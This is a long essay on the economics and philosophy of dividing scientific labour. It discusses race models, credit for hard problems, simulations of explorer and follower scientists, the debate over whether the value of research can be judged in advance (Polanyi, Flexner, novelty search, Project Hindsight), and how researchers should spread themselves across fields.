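| Alice and Bob | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Alice and Carol | 6.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Bob and Carol | 0 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 0.56 |
| All three | 3.89 | −0.05 | −0.84 | 0.26 |

If Alice and Bob are already in the race, Carol's entry would bring the total capital to 19. She could expect 15 × 4/19, or 3.16, but entering costs 4, so she stays out to avoid an average loss of 0.84.

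Bob would also stay out if Alice and Carol had entered without him, so there are two stable outcomes. Bergstrom and colleagues expect Alice and Bob to enter, because Carol would lose more than Bob by joining a full race by mistake, and Bob would lose more than Carol by wrongly staying out. They prove that, in general, the scientists with the most capital enter and everyone else carries on with ordinary work.

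Carol has judged her own interests correctly, but the world might still be better off if she joined. With her help, the solution would arrive 0.07 units of time sooner. If society bears her entry cost of 4 and doesn't discount later benefits, she should join when the solution is worth more than 57 per unit of time. The other work that people give up doesn't affect this comparison, because a larger group finishes proportionally sooner. By the same calculation, Bob should join Alice only if the solution is worth more than 24 per unit of time.

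So if deciphering the symbols is worth 10 per unit of time, Bob enters the race when he should leave it to Alice. If it is worth 100, Carol stays out even though she should enter. The prize attracts the right number of people only when the solution is worth between 24 and 57. Bergstrom and colleagues likewise conclude that a race can attract too many scientists or too few, since each scientist considers the chance of beating the others, while society benefits only from the time saved.

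### When sharing results drives people away

In a second example, Bergstrom and colleagues describe a case where publishing partial results, as scientists usually do, doesn't speed up discovery. Economists of science usually say that it does. In the example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. They must first find the mutations responsible and then work out how those mutations act. The first step is worth a reward of 60 and the second a reward of 30. Daniela's capital is 10 and Elton's is 6.

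If Daniela and Elton publish each stage as they finish it, both work on the first stage, but only Daniela continues to the second. After subtracting the value of the other work he would give up, Elton could expect 5.6 from the second stage, which is less than the 6 he must put in to enter it. If only a complete answer counts, the large reward for the first stage comes only when the second is finished, so Elton stays until the end.

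Bergstrom and colleagues calculate a net benefit to society of 55.28 without sharing and 51.03 with it, but a recalculation from their inputs doesn't reproduce these totals. Without sharing, the answer comes about 5% sooner, but the second scientist's extra work and entry cost outweigh that gain unless the answer is worth roughly ten times as much as they assumed. The example shows that sharing can slow a discovery, but it is poor evidence that sharing makes society worse off. A funder who worried about losing Elton could also keep the publications and pay more for the second stage.

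### Extra credit for hard problems

Kleinberg and Oren argue in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a community can achieve more when it gives too much credit to a few famous problems, a practice scientists often complain about. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarises their main finding as being that a community may have to over-reward its key challenges to make sure that researchers who follow their own interests solve them.

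Two researchers can each choose between an easy problem worth 6 and a hard one worth 10. Each has a 90% chance of solving the easy problem and a 20% chance of solving the hard one. If credit matches those values and both choose the easy problem, they produce 5.94 in expectation, and each can expect 2.97 in credit. Neither will switch to the hard problem, because the expected credit there is only 2. But the community would do better if one did, since the expected total would rise to 7.4. If the community exaggerates the hard problem's importance and gives 15 units of credit for solving it, the expected credit for switching rises to 3, so one researcher will switch.

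A problem's high reputation is therefore not a reliable measure of its importance, even in a community that works well. Colleagues may admire a problem more than its solution deserves, and this may be useful because the admiration makes up for the high chance of failure. A researcher who cares about the good she does should use the 10 instead of the 15 in her own calculation.

Fear of being scooped can also help. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) added a penalty for being scooped to Kleinberg and Oren's model. Without the penalty, the best allocation of identical researchers can be worth up to twice as much as the one they reach by following their own interests. With the penalty, it is always worth less than 1.5 times as much, presumably because researchers become more reluctant to join crowded problems.

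### Simulated scientists

Scientists in these models know which approaches exist. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who have to discover them. Each point on an imaginary landscape represents a research approach, and its height represents the significance of what scientists would learn by using it. Some of the scientists ignore everyone else's work, "followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches.

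In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, groups made up only of mavericks did far better than the others, and adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive. Many people took this as support for originality. Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson later found errors behind these conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon hadn't shown any benefit from mixing strategies. They also tried more complicated landscapes, where it was doubtful whether learning from other scientists helped.

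Johanna Thoma attributed the original result to implausible assumptions about how scientists move and what they can see. In her revised model, a mixture of explorers and followers does do better, provided scientists can move far enough from their current approach and know enough about work unlike their own. The pivot penalty suggests that real scientists don't always meet those conditions.

Kevin Zollman studied a different problem, in which a community gives up on a good idea too soon. In a simple example, a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%, but doctors don't know how good the new one is. Two groups each try it on ten patients and will drop it if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is a 13% chance that they both drop the better treatment and never learn their mistake. If they decide separately, the chance is 3%.

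Separation has a disadvantage when the new treatment is worse. If it cures only 40% of patients, there is a 24% chance that the groups continue with it when they pool their results, but a 60% chance that at least one continues when they decide separately. Zollman found that a community can preserve disagreement by limiting communication or by having members with very strong opinions, but that a community with both may never settle on the truth. He concluded that diversity should be temporary.

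These corrections leave little support for the claim that mavericks are generally better scientists. The more modest claim still holds that a community can benefit from people who search in different ways, and *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review, attributes many of the benefits of dividing research to such differences. But the size of the benefit depends on how hard the problem is, how far people can move and how much they know about one another's work, and no simulation can establish how many mavericks a real field needs.

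### Do real scientists crowd together?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly*, measured how strongly new papers concentrate on topics that already have many papers. Outside the top journals, a topic ten times as large as another gained about eight times as many new papers in mathematics, five times in physics, four in economics and three in biomedicine. This tendency was weaker in top journals.

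These figures are compatible with crowding but don't prove it. All of them are below ten, so small topics were growing faster relative to their size than large ones. A large topic may also deserve more new papers because it matters more, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good objective measure of a topic's scientific value.

AI may be changing how researchers spread out across problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, which for most of that period meant older kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations,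 and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner.

Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by using another model to represent each paper as a point, with similar papers close together. In each discipline, they repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers who built on AI work engaged less with each other.

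The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63% is based on a comparison of AI papers with other papers, not on a decline over time. AI papers are only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by nearly 5%. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. AI users' advantage in output remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious people may adopt new tools sooner.

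They found that AI papers concentrate in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority explained almost none of this pattern. If so, the tools make some topics much easier to study than others, and citations reward researchers for moving to them, but the tools haven't made anyone less curious. Questions with little data, including some about the origins of natural phenomena, could lose researchers even if nobody decides that they matter less.

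Chatbots may also lead researchers to crowd onto the same problems. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that their answers converged. Laboratories that ask such models what to study next may therefore get much the same suggestions, even if they use different models. The experiment doesn't show that the shared hypotheses were bad, and human experts with the same training may also converge.

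### Diversity is not a reason to stay put

The models support spreading researchers out only because each extra person adds less to a crowded approach. Researchers should therefore move to fields where they would do more good, but only until one more person would do equal good in any field. People often use the value of diversity to defend whatever they already do, but science's need for people in every field isn't enough to show that a beetle specialist should go on studying beetles.

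With logarithmic returns, that means dividing people among fields in proportion to the good that doubling each field would do. By the earlier estimates based on Ord's figures, doubling AI safety would remove three times as much risk as doubling pandemic prevention. Of the 8,600 people in the two fields, about 6,450 should therefore work on AI safety and 2,150 on pandemics, compared with 1,100 and 7,500 now. Diversity is thus a reason to keep a quarter of these people in pandemic prevention, but it doesn't justify the present division. Someone who rejects Ord's figures would get a different division, but probably not the present one either.

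Similarly, a researcher who is unsure which field is best should choose the second best as a hedge only if it has too few people for the hedge to work. A community might hedge this way so that some of its members learn whether the second field deserves more people, but if thousands already work there, it doesn't need her to join them.

### The portfolio view

On the portfolio view of research, a scientist judges a project partly by what it adds to her community's other work, just as an investor judges a share partly by what it adds to the rest of a portfolio. One scientist can then sensibly choose a project that would be reckless for the whole community to choose.

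Suppose 100 researchers can each choose a safe project that does 3 units of good or a risky one with a 5% chance of doing 100, which is worth 5 units on average. If they all take different risks and the outcomes are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one project succeeds. If the projects all rely on the same doubtful idea, and so succeed or fail together, there is a 95% chance that they all fail. Even when the risks are independent, each researcher will probably fail, and may need a funder who doesn't treat an honest failure as a waste.

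This gives a researcher a reason to ask what could make her colleagues' projects fail together. If every AI safety group assumes that future systems will resemble today's language models, a project that would also work on a different kind of system may be worth more than its own chance of success suggests, as long as it has some chance of succeeding.

### When should people coordinate?

In a field of 10,000 people, one newcomer hardly affects the value of anyone else's work, so she can treat the number of people working on each problem as fixed. In a group of six, her choice can noticeably change the value of the others' work. If two of them are considering the same neglected question, a conversation may save a year of duplicated work. They can also decide who is better suited to which question, since comparative advantage depends on what the others could do instead.

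A large group also needs to coordinate when many of its members follow the same advice at once. In the earlier example of two invented fields, the small field B was a better choice than the large field A only until 300 people had joined it. If 1,000 people move from A to B at once, the next person to join B will do only about a third as much good as they would in A.

Researchers could avoid this by moving in stages and watching how many have already moved. If they can't communicate, each could move with a probability of 30%, which would send about 300 people to B. In practice, differences in taste, skill and family circumstances already lead some people to choose different fields. A published ranking should still include the number of people each field can absorb before the advice changes.

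Coordination is hardest when an approach needs a critical mass, as with the three chemists who would gain only if they left together. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science shape the division of research, along with scientists' separate choices. Changing methods is hard, so decisions about training and recruitment matter. Kitcher also expected the need to retrain to make it harder for scientists to move between fields.

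A central plan is risky because one committee's mistake could remove every alternative at once. A public list of who is trying what would be less risky. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where people register AI-generated hypotheses. A laboratory could then see how many others had received the same suggestion and still choose to test it.

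## Can the importance of research be judged in advance?

A researcher who chooses by expected impact has to estimate how much good a discovery would do before anyone has made it. Many scientists think this is impossible. They believe the discoveries that changed the world most looked useless at first, so a researcher who tries to pick important work will miss them and would do better to follow her curiosity.

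### The uses of relativity

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi supported this view with a story in *The Republic of Science* (1962). In January 1945, someone asked him and Bertrand Russell on a BBC radio programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although the theory was forty years old. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation E = mc².

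Polanyi added that Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began, because the bomb also depended on a dozen or more major discoveries not yet made. He concluded that science advances by unpredictable steps and that its practical benefits, as by-products of those steps, are "doubly unpredictable". He thought people could stop science but not steer it towards the public good.

The story is weaker than it looks because Polanyi and Russell had missed something that specialists already knew. Soon after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, others had seen that a bomb might be possible, and by January 1945 physicists at Los Alamos had been designing one in secret for almost two years. Nobody could have predicted the bomb in 1905, but a physicist choosing a project in 1939 could have foreseen it. The uses of research seem to become easier to predict as the research gets closer to them.

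Polanyi thought scientists should take problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for them and judge a problem's importance by the standards of their profession. He wanted funders to move money from exhausted fields to the "growing points" of science. He therefore accepted that people can compare fields by the discoveries they are likely to produce, and denied only that they can compare them by practical benefit. His objection did not cover research in industrial and government laboratories, and he accepted that scientists might turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency.

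Polanyi's evidence against central planning came from an attempt to measure neglectedness. In 1945 the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, proposed that the Royal Society list the subjects British universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended a few new schools of research, including one for analytic chemistry. Polanyi was a professor of chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there told him about the recommendation.

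Polanyi thought universities should hire the most distinguished scientist they could get, whatever the subject. Manchester had done this with its chair of physics, which went in turn to Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett, each of whom worked in a branch of physics that was rare at the time. But a new field may have no distinguished scientists yet, and under this rule it might never get any. One committee's failure also doesn't show that no committee could succeed, although Polanyi compared it to the impossibility principles on which physicists build their theories. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions need to be more moderate.

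### Flexner's useless knowledge

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had made a similar argument with many more examples in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He once asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful worker in science. Eastman named the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that Marconi was inevitable and that his share in radio was practically negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, Heinrich Hertz had detected them in the late 1880s, and neither had cared about practical uses.

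Flexner's argument is about counterfactual impact. If somebody else would soon have built a radio, Marconi only made it arrive sooner. But somebody else would probably have found Maxwell's equations too, and Flexner didn't ask how long that would have taken. His argument works only if the delay would have been much longer for Maxwell's equations than for the radio. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from Maxwell having come first.

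Like the usual defences of physics, Flexner's essay includes only research that turned out to be useful. He admitted that his policy would waste money and support some harmless cranks, but said that all the waste in developing bacteriology was nothing compared with its benefits. That may be right for bacteriology, one of the greatest successes in the history of medicine. A funder would need to compare waste with benefits for all the sciences people pursued out of curiosity, including the disappointing ones.

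Some of his own examples are evidence against his view. He credits the calculus of probability, which later made insurance possible, to mathematicians who wanted to rationalise gambling, which was a practical aim. Workmen in a French factory discovered a better way of spinning rayon by accident, when the water supply failed and the thread spun better without it. Chance discoveries therefore don't require aimless research, since they also happen to people who are trying to make something.

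Flexner also argued that knowledge is valuable for its own sake, like music and art, whether or not it proves useful. Robert Wilson defended his particle accelerator in a similar way.

### A robot that did better without a goal

Flexner and Polanyi relied on history. Two computer scientists, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, built a case in which aiming at a goal really does prevent people from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, had a program search for a small neural network that could steer a simulated robot through a maze:

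1. The program creates many networks, lets each one steer the robot for a fixed time, and records where the robot stops.
2. It gives each network a score.
3. It copies the networks with the highest scores, makes small random changes to the copies, and tries again.

In the ordinary version, a network scores more the closer its robot stops to the goal. In the other version, which Lehman and Stanley call novelty search, the goal doesn't affect the score. The program compares the robot's stopping place with those of other current robots and with an archive of earlier ones that had stopped somewhere unusual. The score is the average distance to the k nearest of these places:

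novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) ÷ k

A maze can have a dead end that runs almost up to the goal, while the real route starts by leading away from it.

| Robot | Distance from the goal | Average distance from the nearest earlier stopping places |
|---|---|---|
| A, in the dead end | 2 | 0.1 |
| B, around the first corner of the real route | 12 | 5 |

A search that scores robots by their closeness to the goal copies A. Nearly every change that would get A's descendants out of the dead end first takes them farther from the goal, which lowers their scores, so they stay there. Novelty search copies B, because so many robots have already stopped in the dead end. Some of B's descendants get around the next corner, where no robot has been, so the program copies them too. Eventually one reaches the goal, because it is one of the few places robots haven't yet been.

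Lehman and Stanley call Robot B a stepping stone. It doesn't resemble a solution because the walls force any successful robot to move away from the goal first. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backward.

| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by searching for the goal | Runs solved by random selection |
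|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tried |

In the hard maze, aiming for the goal was no better than choosing at random. Even in the medium maze, aiming for the goal took about 56,000 attempts on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. Novelty search also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than those from a search that rewarded walking. A search that rewards distance may settle on robots that fall as far forward as possible, but one that rewards novelty soon runs out of new ways to fall and has to try other movements.

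The last row of the table matters most for researchers. Without the outer walls, a robot could always find somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, where it learned nothing about the maze. Scientists can easily do the same. A biologist could measure every beetle in a forest and record thousands of new facts without getting closer to an important discovery. Novelty is useful only when something, such as other scientists' sense of what is interesting, keeps the search in a promising area.

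The choice of what counts as new matters too. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot stopped, which also determined whether it had solved the maze. When they recorded only its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. In the original test, successful runs took about 35,000 attempts on average. A whole science can make that many attempts, but one researcher might complete twenty projects. The experiment is therefore a better argument for variety across a community than for an individual researcher ignoring her goal.

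The losing program was also a crude planner. It scored each robot only by how close it came to the goal, while a person with a map would walk away from the goal when the route required it. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a new microscope will help to cure a disease can include that value in her estimate, even though a microscope doesn't look like a cure. Lehman and Stanley answer that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify the stepping stones in advance.

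In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman apply the idea far beyond robots. They point out that jazz and blues led to rock and roll, although nobody in the early twentieth century could have predicted it or was trying to create it. But since nobody was trying, the example doesn't show that people fail when they aim at a goal. People did aim for a polio vaccine and got one, though they relied on earlier advances in growing viruses.

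### Tracing useful advances to their origins

In the 1960s the American government tried to find out how often useful technology comes from undirected research, which anecdotes and mazes can't show. For *Project Hindsight* (1969), the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had teams of specialists compare 20 recent weapons and other military systems with the equipment they replaced. The teams traced the improvements back to 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it.

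The teams found that 61% of the events were aimed at a specific military system. Over 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), only a handful came from basic science. An early draft called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After the National Science Foundation and another agency expressed concern, the final version said that recent science had contributed most when it was "oriented" (both quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine).

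The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, then commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. It found that all five originated in research with no practical mission. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, such research made up about 70% of the events it traced and was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

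The two studies reached opposite conclusions largely because they covered different periods. Project Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. The TRACES history of ferrites, a material used in early computer memory, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests that a 50-year window would probably have shown basic science playing a significant role in several of the Hindsight weapons. TRACES stopped counting at innovation and so left out the engineering that followed.

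Counting events also gives each one equal weight. Hindsight counted the transistor, one of the few events it credited to basic science, as one event in 710, even though it transformed every later weapon with a computer in it. The study's director warned readers against using the results to judge the value of scientific knowledge as a whole.

A third study, published by Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps in 1976, had more influence on medicine. They identified the research articles they judged essential for later clinical advances and classified 62% of them as basic research. Funders often cited the result, but Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reported that Jonathan Grant of RAND and colleagues had reassessed the study and found its method ambiguous and its result unreliable.

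Even if the 62% figure were reliable, a researcher couldn't use it to choose between basic and applied work without knowing how much of each had been done. If 80% of all medical papers at the time were basic, an applied paper was about two and a half times as likely as a basic one to prove essential. If only 40% were basic, basic papers had an advantage of about the same size.

All three studies started with successes and worked backwards. A fairer test would take every project that a funder supported in a given year and track whether each one led to a drug, a patent or nothing. This would include the failures, but it would still miss benefits that appeared after the study ended. Patents would also be a poor guide to cheap treatments such as oral rehydration therapy.

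### Can experts pick the winners?

Polanyi trusted scientists to judge one another's work, and he described a case where their instinct seemed right. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that appeared to show hydrogen atoms giving a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. Other physicists couldn't find a mistake, but they didn't believe the result and didn't bother to repeat the work. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring it, but he also noted that Max Planck's quantum theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance.

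Project Hindsight found more mistakes of the second kind. A significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people whose contemporaries didn't recognise them as experts. In a sample of these cases, the scientist and his peers knew about each other's work but strongly disagreed about his approach. He left the group, found money elsewhere and turned out to be right. These cases are a good reason for a field to have several funders, but they don't show that dissenters are usually right, because the teams didn't look for those who left and failed.

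Experts can be useful judges even if most of their predictions are wrong. Suppose reviewers divide proposals into a better half, in which 12% lead to something important, and a worse half, in which 8% do. Predicting success for every proposal in the better half would be wrong 88% of the time, but funding that half would produce 50% more successes than funding the other. To measure such a difference, funders would have to support some of the proposals that reviewers disliked, because projects that are never carried out have no results to compare.

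### What nobody can predict, and what they can

The objection confuses the question of how much good solving a problem would do with the question of which research will help solve it. We can know roughly how many people malaria kills, and that ending it would do a great deal of good, and more than curing baldness, without foreseeing any discovery. The surprises in Flexner's stories concern only the second question, since they suggest that the cure for malaria might come from an unexpected part of biology or chemistry.

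The objection is much stronger for fields defined by a subject instead of a problem, such as fundamental physics. Their benefits are spread over many problems that nobody has connected with them yet, so a method that scores one problem at a time will tend to leave those benefits out.

But researchers can still compare the average results of different fields. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year, but it can charge more for those with thatched roofs. Suppose 2% of projects in one field eventually save lives, 0.2% do in another, and the successes are equally large. Nobody can pick the successful projects in advance, but the average project in the first field saves ten times as many lives, so a person who wants to save lives should prefer that field.

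Those averages are hard to estimate when a few discoveries do most of the good. Take a field where one project in 1,000 does 10,000 units of good and the rest do 1 unit each. The true average is about 11. Someone who examines 100 past projects has a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary ones, in which case she will put the average at 1. If her sample includes one great discovery, she will put it at about 101. A field's record can therefore mislead people badly, particularly if the field is young. An economist writing in OpenMind calls the uncertainties about the benefits of basic research "simply immense", but thinks economic analysis can still help people who don't expect too much of it.

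Large uncertainty is a reason to treat fields as more alike than their scores suggest. But even a researcher who thought the available evidence couldn't show any field to be more important than another should still choose by neglectedness and personal fit, rather than by curiosity alone. Curiosity might be part of personal fit, since people tend to work harder on what interests them.

### When the benefits would come too late

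Project Hindsight found that basic research aimed at a specific problem was used in a military system after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. That matches TRACES, which found that undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Slow results are still useful against most diseases, but they may be worthless against a danger that must be dealt with by a certain date.

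Ord's median forecast is that transformative AI will arrive in about 12 years. If the yearly chance of its arrival stays constant, research that takes nine years to become useful has a 59% chance of being ready before then, and research that takes 25 years has a 24% chance. To be worth choosing for use before transformative AI, the slower research would have to do about two and a half times as much good if it was ready in time. Curiosity-driven work could overcome this disadvantage if its successes were large enough.

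Researchers who want practical results soon can also build on earlier work done out of curiosity. Flexner observed that Frederick Banting's discovery of insulin for diabetes, and the discovery of liver extract for a deadly form of anaemia, came from scientists who saw that enough "useless" knowledge had accumulated for them to ask practical questions. A researcher who wants results within ten years might do better to search for unused findings than to start work that others will use in thirty years.

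### Research for both understanding and use

The political scientist Donald Stokes thought the usual contrast between pure and applied research was a mistake. In his book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he asked separately whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it aims at a use. Niels Bohr, who studied the structure of the atom, sought only understanding, while Thomas Edison sought only use. Stokes named the kind of research that seeks both after Louis Pasteur, whose work did so.

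Flexner had noticed the same thing about Pasteur, who drew far-reaching theoretical conclusions from his work on diseased grapevines and beer brewing. Pasteur thought constantly about use, which contradicts Flexner's claim, in the same essay, that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come about if Pasteur and the others had been thinking about practical use.

Some of the best evidence for Stokes's category comes from Project Hindsight. Four groups of scientific events mattered to many of the weapons: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of the work was independent of any particular weapon, and the people guiding it were free to choose their methods, but they were acutely aware of the problems that design engineers faced.

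Nobody has a good estimate of how often such research is available. It exists when people can't solve a practical problem because they don't know some basic fact. The microbiologist who could study how a soil bacterium pumps out an antibiotic may be in this position, if disease-causing bacteria resist drugs in the same way. She could then learn something fundamental, help patients and still expect an answer in two years. But if patients go untreated mainly because they can't afford existing drugs, understanding the pump won't help them much.

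The category also describes what a researcher is trying to do, not how likely she is to succeed or how much good would follow. Almost any grant applicant can promise both understanding and use, and a project that offers both may still be far less important than another. Work on the pump might be both interesting and useful within microbiology, but the microbiologist would still have to decide whether to leave it to work on the influenza vaccine.
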